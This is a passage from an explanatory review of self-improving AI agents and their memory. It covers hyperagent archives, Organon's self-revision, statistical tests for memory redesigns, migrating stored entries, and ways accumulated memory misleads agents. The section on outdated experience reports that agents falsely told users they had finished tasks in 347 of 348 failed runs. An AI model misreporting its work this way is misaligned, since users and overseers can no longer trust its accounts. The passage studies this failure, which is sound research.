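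The zeros for paper review make the differences look larger than they are. The first version failed because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so a score of 0.71 is about 20 points better than accepting nearly everything. Without an archive, the median was zero, so at least three of the five runs ended without an agent that got any answers right, probably because none of those runs had solved the format problem.

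The test without an archive also removes two things at once, the record of other versions and the option of going back to one. Each new version replaces the old one even if it is worse, so a bad edit stays until a later edit undoes it. The drop in scores shows that keeping earlier versions is valuable, but not whether the agent learned anything from reading about them. A run that let the agent restore earlier versions but hid their history would help answer that.

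### The notes that hyperagents kept

Some hyperagents gave themselves a memory without being asked to. In the example Zhang and colleagues publish, the agent wrote a small tool that could store an entry under a name, retrieve an entry by name and list all the names. The tool adds the time to each entry and saves everything in a file. The backbone model's training data probably included many similar programs, so the model didn't have to invent the idea.

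The file held comparisons between versions, explanations and plans. Several entries are about paper review:

| Generation | Accuracy | Papers accepted | The agent's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | Too harsh |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | Best balance |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | The changes in generation 65 over-corrected |

The agent used these to plan its next change, which would list specific reasons to reject a paper, set explicit thresholds and reject borderline papers by default. The agent aimed for an accuracy of 62–64%. In a separate file, it traced the failure to phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair", which had made the reviewer too lenient.

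These notes cover everything in the table at the start of this section except the old code, which is in the archive. Scores alone would have shown that generation 66 was worse than generation 64, but the notes also record a likely cause, which the next version can act on.

These summaries can be wrong, like other stored entries. Another summary lists generation 64 as *rejecting* 53% of papers, but the other figures for that generation fit an acceptance rate of 53%, so the summary probably swapped acceptance and rejection. The difference is small here, but the same mistake for generation 55 would have made a harsh reviewer look lenient.

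The agent looks up entries by name instead of comparing embeddings. This is enough for a file with a few dozen entries, because the agent can read all the names. Compared with Wikipedia's old description of a "seed improver", the hyperagent did add long-term memory to its own program, but that memory is not RAG in the sense of a search by content.

### Did the notes help?

The best evidence comes from moving hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards and had it produce grading agents. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the grading score rose. They also tried moving only one of the hyperagent's two parts.

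| What came from the earlier run | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Only the code that solves tasks | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The meta agents had evidently become better at improving other agents, and this ability carried over to a subject they had never worked on. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test.

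Zhang and colleagues read the agents' code and attribute the difference to features such as persistent memory and a program that tracks scores over time. The same meta agents had also learned to analyse evaluation results, detect one-sided answers and build prompts from templates. Any of these could account for much of the gain, especially because every agent began with a grading score of zero and first had to learn the answer format. No published comparison removes only the memory, so its contribution is unknown.

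The head start also shrank with time. In another test, the hyperagents could keep changing their meta agents for 200 rounds. Those from the earlier runs reached 0.64, and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience seems to have saved time, but it didn't clearly raise the final score.

In another experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random selection, and in every run they added a bonus for versions with few children. The average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. These differences could again be due to chance. An agent can therefore redesign how it uses its archive, but there is no evidence yet that it does so better than its designers.

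### Organon: one agent that revises itself as it works

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents build up families of agents and select among them. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that revises its own scaffold while it works on a problem. For each problem, the agent has 100 attempts to write a program that scores as high as possible.

Organon's main agent chooses an earlier program to build on, and a worker agent with its own prompt writes a new version. After a batch of attempts, the main agent reads the results and decides whether to change its own methods. It can edit the rules for choosing programs, its tools, its memory, the workers' instructions and the loop that runs them all. It can't change the official scoring or the limit of 100 attempts.

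Every revision preserves the history, which contains the programs, their scores and parents, the workers' reports, and the revisions with the reasons for them. The software can also remove any component it adds. If the agent removes a new selection rule, the previous rule takes effect again. The programs found under the new rule stay in the history, so the agent can reject a method without losing what it learned from using it.

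Over 21 problems, Organon made between 2 and 22 revisions per run, with a median of 11. It changed its memory in every run.

### A memory with no content

One of these problems, AHC027, is a programming contest task to write a program that plans a repeating cleaning route. It shows how an agent can build, break and repair a memory within a single run.

1. The first four programs were all worse than the starting program. The agent ran the starting program three more times and found that the differences were too large to be noise.
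2. It added a digest of recent attempts to the workers' prompts, so that they could see what others had tried and how the score had changed.
3. To describe each attempt, the digest copied the first line of the worker's report. Every report opened with the same preamble about verification, so the digest said nothing about what anyone had tried.
4. The agent read its own digest, noticed the problem and changed the code to copy the line that described the change.
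5. It then used the repaired digest to sort the attempts. Of eight that changed how the program builds a route, six had clearly made it worse, one had made almost no difference and one had helped. Changes to how the program improves an existing route had almost always helped.
6. It directed the workers towards improving routes. In the next batch, a worker added an exactly scored 2-opt move, a standard technique that reverses part of a route to see if this makes it better.

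The agent later copied this move into another line of programs, where it helped again. By the end of the run, the route's cost had fallen by 14.9%.

A test that only counted entries or confirmed retrieval would have missed the fault in step 3, because the store had an entry for every attempt and the entries reached the prompts. The entries were like notes from Monday's work on the date bug that all read "I have checked this change".

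The breakthrough followed the repair, but this was one run with many other changes, so a worker might have found the 2-opt move without it. The repair more clearly helped in step 5, where the agent couldn't have used the digest to sort its attempts without a description of each one.

Other runs had similar faults. In one, the scaffold gave workers the ID of an earlier report instead of the report itself. In another, the agent was supposed to explore topics that nobody had tried, but its code couldn't parse the workers' topic labels, so it treated every topic as untried.

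Sometimes the agent stored the wrong kind of information. When packing 26 circles into a square, it saved the programs that produced the best arrangements. Their output depended on how much time had passed, so running one again gave a slightly different arrangement. After 17 attempts with almost no progress, the agent saved the positions and sizes of the circles and gave them to every worker as a starting point. The record improved in the next batch.

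### Keeping what failed

Organon undid at least one of its earlier changes in 12 of the 21 runs. In one run, it had assigned some work to a model that the catalogue recommended for difficult reasoning. Ten programs later, the scores were no better and a batch took 45 minutes instead of 20, so it went back to the default model. In another run, it raised the number of simultaneous workers from five to eight, found that it was producing fewer programs per minute, and returned to five.

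Discarded programs can also become useful later. In one run, the agent reversed a selection rule by mistake, so it kept the five weakest programs and dropped the strongest. The dropped programs were still in the history, and after correcting the rule, the agent brought back one that became an ancestor of the final winner. In a database problem, the agent noticed that the starting program, long out of use, still had the best result on one of five datasets.

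A history helps only if the agent checks the right part of it, and this agent missed at least one mistake. In the same database problem, Ahmed and colleagues later found a reversed sign in one of its formulas, which had steered some attempts away from improving speed.

### Organon's scores

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other systems that use a language model to search for better programs: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. All four used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and had at most 100 attempts per problem, although Organon used another DeepSeek model for 38 attempts on three problems.

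| Type of problem | Problems | Organon alone best | Tied for best | Another system better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster code for graphics chips | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mathematical constructions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Computer systems | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the contest problems, Organon averaged 2,478.6 on hidden test cases, 20.5% above EvoX, the next best. More than half of this lead came from two of the ten problems. Some of the other wins were tiny, such as a data-transfer cost of 618.06 against EvoX's 618.09.

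The limit of 100 attempts doesn't make the computation equal, because Organon's main agent also uses model calls to study the results and write tools. In several runs, it had workers repair a faulty program before the attempt received its official score. A simpler system given the same total computation might have come closer to Organon's results.

The scores also don't show that the revisions caused the gains. Ahmed and colleagues report that in 14 of the 21 runs, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come after it even if it had no effect. Ahmed and colleagues ran Organon only once on each problem and didn't test a version that couldn't revise itself. They say that future work should include repeated runs and tests of individual revisions.

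Organon also starts each problem with its original scaffold, so the agent that learned to check its digest in AHC027 doesn't bring that lesson to the next contest. Its memory lasts through a long investigation, but Tuesday's agent would need memory that lasts across jobs. Ahmed and colleagues name this as another next step.

### When a record of successes makes new ideas alike

An archive can also narrow the search. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* with SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training text and updates its weights with it. In the original method, people write the template that specifies what kind of text the model should produce. With one template, called Rewrite, the model rewords a passage several times. With another, called Implications, it writes statements that follow from the passage.

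Cheong and colleagues let the model, Qwen3-8B, write the templates. In each round it proposed five, used them to produce training text from 50 passages, and trained separate copies of itself on the results. Each copy then answered questions about a passage without seeing it. In one version of the experiment, the model had no record of earlier templates. In the other, an archive stored every template with its accuracy and its normalised gain:

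gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If training raises accuracy from 30% to 44%, the gain is 0.14/0.70, or 0.2. Before each round, the model received the two best and two worst templates in the archive.

The model's templates did about as well as the Implications template without the archive and better with it. Their accuracy peaked at 45.1%, below the Rewrite template's 50.3%.

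The archive's advantage may have come from the examples it started with rather than from remembering the model's own attempts. Cheong and colleagues started it with the two best and two worst of SEAL's existing templates. The best two probably included Rewrite, the strongest human-written template. The model with an archive therefore had good examples from the first round that the other model never saw. Starting with an empty archive would be a fairer test.

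In both versions, the new templates quickly became more alike. Cheong and colleagues found that the archive gave some protection at first but could also speed up this loss of variety. This is likely because the archive always shows the model the current best two templates. If the model imitates them and one of the imitations scores slightly higher, the next round's examples are even more similar.

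The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule counters this by lowering a version's weight each time it produces a working child. Organon added a similar rule during the AHC027 run, after six of eight attempts had started from the same program and all six had made it worse. The rule cut a program's chance of selection by 70% for each time it had been chosen in the last four selections. After 20 attempts without a new best program, the next batch produced one. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an archive like theirs may also need an explicit reward for templates that differ from earlier ones.

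## How is a change to the memory tested, and what happens to old entries?

Suppose an agent rewrites its retrieval procedure so that it always fetches a repository's notes on running the tests. It solved 42 of 60 tasks with the old procedure and solves 44 with the new one. The improvement may be due to the change or to luck. If the agent adopts the new procedure, it also has to decide what to do with several hundred entries that it wrote for the old one.

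### A basic test

A sound test changes the memory design and nothing else.

1. Freeze the backbone model, the tools, the set of tasks and the limit on computation.
2. Give the old and new designs identical copies of the store, and run both on the same tasks in the same order.
3. Repeat the runs, and try other task orders too.
4. Compare the results task by task, and choose at most one new design.
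5. Run that design and the old one on held-out tasks that played no part in writing or choosing it.
6. Adopt the new design if its lead on the held-out tasks exceeds a margin fixed in advance. Otherwise restore the old code and the old store.

Step 5 guards against a design that works only on the tasks used to develop it. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that repairs a question-answering system. In an early run, the repairs raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the questions used to develop them, but by only 4 points on held-out questions.

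### How far luck can move a score

If an agent solves each task with probability *p* and attempts *n* independent tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a 70% success rate on 60 tasks, the standard error is √(0.21/60) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. The measured rate will differ from the true rate by more than that about one time in three.

Choosing the best-scoring of several designs biases its score upward. Suppose three new designs are all exactly as good as the old one, with a true success rate of 70%. Their scores will still differ, and the highest will be on average about 0.85 standard errors above the true rate. On 60 tasks, that is about 5 points, and with ten designs it would be about 9. MemEvolve chose among three new designs on 60 tasks in each round, so chance could easily have decided which one survived.

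Testing the winner on fresh held-out tasks removes this bias, because luck on the first set of tasks doesn't carry over. The winner's expected score on the fresh tasks is 70% again. But the bias returns if the agent keeps using the same held-out tasks to choose between designs.

Running both designs on the same tasks reduces the noise itself. Let *dᵢ* be the new design's score on task *i* minus the old design's score, and *d̄* the average of these differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average as

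SE = √(Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)))

In the example above, suppose the new procedure solved four tasks that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one solved. The average difference is 3.3 points, with a standard error of 4.1 points. If the two procedures had attempted different sets of 60 tasks, the standard error would have been 8.2 points. Using the same tasks halves the standard error because the 54 tasks on which the procedures had the same result add almost nothing to the variance of the differences. The average difference is still smaller than its standard error. The agent would need about 360 tasks, with the same proportions of results, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

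*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired comparisons and suggests sampling several answers to each question. But repeated attempts at a task are not independent, so 60 tasks attempted three times each provide less information than 180 different tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for this dependence. It also corrects for every comparison a researcher has made, including those left out of the final report.

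### Why memory is harder to test

These formulas assume that one task doesn't affect another, but an early failure can put a bad lesson in the store and lower the scores on later tasks. The same chance events can therefore affect scores throughout a run, and the only way to measure their effect is to repeat the run from the same starting store.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs for ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, running each method three times with GPT-5-mini. On 180 WebArena tasks on a code-hosting site, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and twelve groups of tasks, memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 cases.

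Task order had a larger effect. WebArena's default order tends to start with easy tasks, so an agent's first memory entries come mostly from successes. In this order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, but with only three runs, this gain could not be distinguished from chance. In two shuffled orders, the agent with ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 percentage points lower than the agent without memory.

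This weakens the case for ReasoningBank, which reported a gain of seven points on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same 684 tasks, Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3% without memory, slightly more than ReasoningBank's older agent scored with memory. Lessons may help a weak agent more than a strong one, but the original test also ran the tasks in the default order.

The effect of task order varies. *EASE* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining an agent's stored skills, reports a test with six orders of the same 120 ALFWorld household tasks. The agent solved between 65 and 69 of them, depending on the order. ALFWorld has only six kinds of task, so a lesson from one task has a good chance of applying to the next. Wei and colleagues compared easy-to-hard sequences with hard-to-easy ones. The simpler methods' results changed a great deal, while ReMem did well in both directions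 and best when the hard tasks came first.

The test also needs to be long enough for the agent to return to the same repositories. Recording how to run a repository's tests takes extra work on the first visit and saves work on later ones. If the 60 tasks come from 60 repositories, the results will include the extra work but none of the savings.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents repeatedly as they work through five episodes of simulated trading. After each episode, the program makes a read-only copy of the memory and tests it on held-out episodes, so that the test can't add to the agent's memory. The study also runs an agent that never updates its memory, and tests each learning agent with its memory switched off.

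The agent without memory was a useful control because it showed how often scores fell through noise rather than forgetting. In some sequences, agents practised one kind of trading for two episodes, spent three on other kinds, and then took the original test again. The agent without memory did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases, compared with 10.6% to 24.1% for agents that kept notes, skills or recent history.

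Lin and colleagues also studied a stricter rule, under which an agent must test an update before adopting it. Harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. The agent's own tests agreed with the held-out results only about 56% of the time, with or without the rule, so the rule reduced harmful updates mainly by making the agent accept fewer changes.

### Regimes: repairs that have to pass a held-out test

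Nakajima's system, Regimes, automates most of the basic test. It uses LongMemEval-S, the smaller version of LongMemEval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answers the benchmark's questions and writes the repairs. The Regimes loop has four steps.

1. Diagnose. The system answers 50 development questions. A program sorts the failures by cause and selects the most common cause that a repair could address.
2. Propose. The model writes a repair. It can change how the system scores retrieved text, how it orders that text, or the prompt for the model that answers.
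3. Test. The program checks the code, runs it in a sandbox and repeats the 50 questions. The repair must reduce the selected kind of failure without lowering overall accuracy.
4. Promote. The program tests the surviving repair on 100 held-out questions, with and without the repair. It adopts the repair if accuracy doesn't fall.

The program records every diagnosis, test and decision in an append-only log, so a person can later check why it adopted a repair.

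Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the held-out questions at the start and end of each run. The last column gives the probability of a result this uneven if each changed answer were equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Split | Before (%) | After (%) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Repairs adopted | Probability |
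|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 82 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.039 |
| B | 77 | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.109 |
| C | 71 | 76 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 |
| D | 78 | 88 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.006 |
| E | 78 | 79 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |

Accuracy rose by 0.05 to 0.10 in four splits and by 0.01 in the fifth. The increases in splits A and D are significant at the 0.05 level. But running five tests makes a false positive more likely, and at a stricter threshold of 0.01 only the increase in split D is significant. The splits also draw on the same 500 questions, so their results are not fully independent.

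In 44 of the 64 failures on the development questions, the relevant text was already in the prompt, but the answering model had trouble combining it, for example when it had to count events across several conversations. So 13 of the 14 adopted repairs changed the model's prompt, with instructions to trust the retrieved text, combine all the sessions and work out dates from when each session took place. Twelve of the 13 attempts to change how the system ranked retrieved text failed the tests.

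Some of the new instructions were too broad. One repair told the model to use the most recent value when answering questions about updated facts. That works when a user moves to a new city. But the benchmark also includes in this category a question about how many times a user has worn her new shoes. The model correctly answered six before the repair but got the question wrong afterward.

Split E shows the weakness of accepting any repair that does no measurable harm. Its five prompt repairs had held-out gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. Nakajima estimates that the answering model's scores vary by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the last two repairs could easily have been useless. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of at least 2 points and stopping when further repairs no longer help. The table gives split E's final score, 79%, because choosing its best intermediate score would have introduced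 selection bias.

It is unclear what these individual gains measure. Nakajima describes each as an improvement over the previous version, but the gains in split D were 8, 5, 8 and 10 points, which would raise accuracy from 78% to 109%. Nakajima attributes this to later repairs reworking the same questions. However, the last gain in each split equals the total gain, even in the number of answers that changed, so the program may have compared each repaired version with the original system.

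The program also used the same 100 held-out questions to test every repair that reached that stage, which happened seven times in split E. A third set of questions, used once at the end, would give a cleaner estimate. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the repairs instead, the gains were similar on splits A, C and D, but the program adopted none of its repairs on the other two.

Regimes hardly changed the memory, so it is better evidence for the value of held-out tests than for the value of redesigning memory. It also avoids the problem of task order, because each LongMemEval question has its own history.

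### What a redesign does to old entries

MemEvolve gave every candidate design an empty store, but a working agent has entries it needs to keep. A new design can cause problems with those entries in several ways.

- Changed fields. Suppose the new design ranks entries by when someone last checked them. Monday's note about the date helper has no such date, so the program has to leave the field blank or guess.
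- New embeddings. A different embedding model places the same text at a different point, so old and new embeddings are not comparable. The program has to embed every entry again, which is called re-indexing.
- Lost links. If the conversion merges two notes about the date helper and gives the result a new identifier, links to the old notes lead nowhere.
- Outdated lessons. An entry may recommend a test script that the project has since deleted. The text survives any conversion intact, and nothing in it tells the agent that the script is gone.

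Few experiments measure the losses from such changes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) point out that commercial systems can already import memories and rebuild indexes, but developers seldom have a controlled measure of the accuracy lost. Their experiment tests changing the embedding model and changing the model that reads and writes the notes, but it doesn't measure lost links.

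Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank often stored advice to use an API (an interface for programs), although the agent could only operate a web browser. It also stored advice to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment didn't allow, so an agent that followed it could wait until time ran out. They then gave the model that writes the lessons clearer rules, error messages and the scoring criteria. In one shuffled order, this recovered 2.9 of the 5 points the agent had lost by using memory. These tools had never existed in the agent's environment, but a lesson about a deleted tool would probably mislead the agent in the same way.

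### Changing the embedding model

Goyal and Ray used 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so a model could get them only from memory. They upgraded the embedding model, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to 1.5, then had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answer the questions.

| Embeddings in the index | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| All old | 42.6 |
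| Half old, half new | 47.5 |
| All new | 54.5 |

The half-converted index lost more than half of the possible gain. Both versions of the embedding model produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted the mixture of old and new embeddings without an error. Re-embedding everything cost about 1.3 cents per history.

For a search engine with hundreds of millions of documents, the same job can take days. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes postponing it by training a small program to translate the new model's embeddings into the old model's space, using a sample of documents embedded by both models. The system can then translate each new query and search the old index.

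*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method is worth using only if it beats the old model, whereas its supporters usually report how close it comes to the new one. In one of the paper's tests, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new model found 88.1%, so the old model already reached 94.7% of the new one's performance. The best of five kinds of translation reached only 64%.

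Another method did much better on the same pair of models. The old index supplies a list of candidates, and the new model embeds and re-ranks them. This method scored within about 0.2 points of the new model after embedding 26.4% of the documents. But the operator can't retire the old index until the new model has embedded everything, so the method only spreads the work out. An agent with a few thousand entries has little reason to use it, because it can build a second index beside the old one, test it and then switch.

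### Starting empty, converting or rebuilding

When the entries themselves have to change, an agent has three options.

| Option | What survives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start with an empty store | Nothing | The agent has to learn everything again |
| Convert the old entries | What the old entries contain | Details they left out stay lost |
| Rebuild from raw logs | Anything in the logs | It costs more, and the model may not manage it |

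An empty store is tolerable if the agent can quickly relearn what it lost. In Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the agent made most of its gains within 100 tasks. But the agent may never get another chance to learn about a user's allergy or the reason for a past decision.

Goyal and Ray had one model write notes about each history and another take over, then compared converting the notes with rebuilding them. In the table, a repair succeeds if it reaches 90% of the new model's accuracy with its own notes.

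| New model | Accuracy with its own notes (%) | Accuracy with inherited notes (%) | Successful conversions | Successful rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.2 | 33.9 | 0 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Qwen could not repair Llama's notes by rewriting them because Llama had left out too much. When Qwen worked from the original histories, it succeeded in 34 cases, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit before finishing the notes.

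Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so on average the inherited notes already met the target and needed no repair. None of the 48 conversions met it, so rewriting must have made the notes worse. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. An agent should therefore test inherited entries before converting them, and may do best to leave them unchanged.

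Changing the writer mattered much less when both models stored facts in a fixed format, as triples with the same set of relations. Accuracy then changed by about a tenth of a point or less. But the format was designed around the facts in these histories, and a coding agent's lessons would be harder to fit into a fixed format.

Goyal and Ray recommend keeping the raw history where privacy rules allow it. They also tested whether 20 of the 160 questions could predict accuracy on the rest. The predictions were off by about 10 points on average, so a check this small can catch a disastrous migration but isn't precise enough to confirm that a migration is good.

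### Going back to an earlier version

If a new design fails after adoption, the agent needs its old memory back. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A pointer marks the current version. To undo a change, the system loads an earlier snapshot, moves the pointer and updates the search index. Restoring is fast, but the copies take up space. If a store grows to 1,000 entries one at a time, the snapshots contain about 500,000 entries in total.

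A user can also ask ChronoMem in ordinary language to return to the version before a certain event. It searches short descriptions of the versions by keyword and embedding. On the LoCoMo conversations, it picked the right version only 20.5% of the time. It still answered questions about the earlier state better than ordinary retrieval, scoring 36.1 against 28.9 out of 100 with Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because neighbouring versions differ little. A program that reverses a failed redesign doesn't need this search, since it can record the version number before the change.

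An agent that undoes a change to its memory design has to restore the code and the store together, because the old code may not be able to read entries in the new format. But restoring the old store also removes what the agent has learned since. Suppose the agent adopts a new design on Tuesday, someone corrects the date helper on Wednesday, and the agent restores Monday's memory on Thursday. The store will again contain the outdated claim that the helper assumes UTC. ChronoMem deletes all later snapshots when it restores an earlier one, whereas Organon keeps its history when it reverses a change. An agent that keeps its raw logs can restore the old design and then use it to process Wednesday's work again.

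## How can accumulated memory make an agent worse or less safe?

Restoring an earlier version of the memory helps only if someone notices that the current one is faulty, and an agent can easily mistake its own error for useful experience. Suppose a helper function returns a date that is an hour late, and the agent subtracts an hour in the code that calls it. The one test it runs passes, so it stores the lesson "if a date is an hour late, subtract an hour". The real cause is daylight saving time, and the fix will fail in winter. A week later the agent sees a similar bug, retrieves the lesson, subtracts an hour and judges this attempt a success too. The store now has two entries with the same bad advice, and the second looks like independent confirmation even though the agent produced it by following the first.

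### Copying past answers

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind ALMA) studied how stored memories affect three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network from its traffic. For each task, the scaffold retrieves one to four earlier tasks along with the agent's answers. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new answer resembled the old answer, which the researchers call "experience-following". This helps when the old answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake.

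The researchers then varied what the agents stored. The table shows success rates in per cent, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model. As a substitute for a careful human reviewer, they identified correct attempts by comparing each answer with the known solution.

| What the store contains | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
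| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts accepted by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with unhelpful entries deleted | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Correct attempts only | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with unhelpful entries deleted | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, although for network attacks the difference was only three tasks out of 1,200. Using a language model to judge which attempts to store helped a lot with hospital records, even though it accepted many wrong answers. The agent solved about 750 of the 2,392 tasks but added 1,781 entries, so at least about 1,030 of them must have been wrong. The judge may have helped by removing the worst attempts, and code that gives a wrong answer can still contain useful parts.

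To measure how errors spread, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the past answers in them with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the normal and corrected versions grew over more tasks when the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that the language model accepted, but closed when it stored only correct attempts.

One rule deleted an entry if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks in which it appeared had gone badly on average. With accurate judgments, this improved all three agents. With the language model's judgments, it lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, probably because it removed good examples. Another rule, which deletes entries that the agent rarely retrieves, reduced the hospital store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy.

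ReasoningBank coped better with an unreliable judge, perhaps because an agent can't copy a short lesson as directly as a complete answer.

### Entries that were once true

A correct entry can cause the same kind of failure after the tools an agent uses change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar, for example, takes a meeting's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other, without being told of the change. The service accepts a request in the old form but ignores the part it doesn't recognise, so an agent that writes "attendees" in the new version creates a meeting with no participants.

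The agent could always search the current documentation, but in one set of tests that documentation was incomplete. For example, it might state that priorities run from 1 to 4 without saying which is highest. Across six models, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience of the service, 100% with up-to-date experience, and 23% with outdated experience.

Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, compared with 88–100% for agents without experience. The 49% came from tests in which the tool definition shown to the model already listed the new field. Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user it had done the task. If the agent also judged its own work before storing it, it would save the outdated request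 again as a success.

Telling the agent about the update barely helped. Telling it to read the documentation helped only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking what the service had stored worked, but took more than twice as many model calls.

In the main test, the earlier task was in the same conversation, but Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills. Many real services would reject an outdated request with an error, which would warn the agent, but others wouldn't. The researchers cite a test in which four of five commercial endpoints ignored an unknown field. They did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may check more often.

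A change can also invalidate entries that don't mention it, as the move to San Francisco did with the entry about the user's New York dentist. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios to test how well models handle outdated memories. The models often accepted an outdated assumption in a user's question and had trouble recognising when a change invalidated related memories.

*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which entries depend on which others. When the program marks the New York address as outdated, it can follow these links and mark the dentist and any planned appointment too. The links have to exist before the change happens. Its benchmark uses chains of only three entries.

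### Lessons that go too far

An agent can also turn a correct observation into a rule that is too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, the simulation of school science experiments. One stored lesson was that a lighter, a fire source or an oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This could lead an agent to look for a lighter when the task is to freeze water. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), an agent should have learned to go back before starting a new search, but it stored the rule to always go back from a results page. Following that rule would stop it from opening any of the results.

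*STRATA* (2026) measured the damage from a similar mistake. On a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding a living thing, an agent without memory succeeded. An agent called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one backbone model and −80 with another.

*STRATA* proposes linking procedures that have opposite goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves the other, along with a warning. The model still has to follow the warning. These links raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people added them by hand, and to 96.7 when a program added them by rule. *STRATA* also argues that abstract lessons such as ReasoningBank's are safer than exact procedures but help less.

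A rule can be true when the agent writes it but false on the next task. In one puzzle game from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the direction of a control reverses between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its saved program to require the direction as an input each time. In the third, it corrected the stored direction and carried the correction into level 6, where it was wrong again. The replay test by Yin and colleagues would not catch this error, because the rule was true on level 4.

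### Memories that don't belong in the prompt

Even an accurate, current entry can make an answer worse if it has nothing to do with the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them a list of facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question. In one set of 200 cases, the facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and they distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. In another 200 cases, the list included the user's beliefs, and the question needed an objective answer. The median model's answer leaned towards those beliefs in 97% of these cases.

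These rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary conversations, because the researchers used a search program to find cases that made several models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They tested only conversations, not agents using tools.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the facts by subject instead of giving the model one long list. Their best format reduced the influence of unrelated facts by 8.8% on average across seven models. Leaving irrelevant facts out of the prompt would probably help more, but the retrieval procedure would have to identify them.

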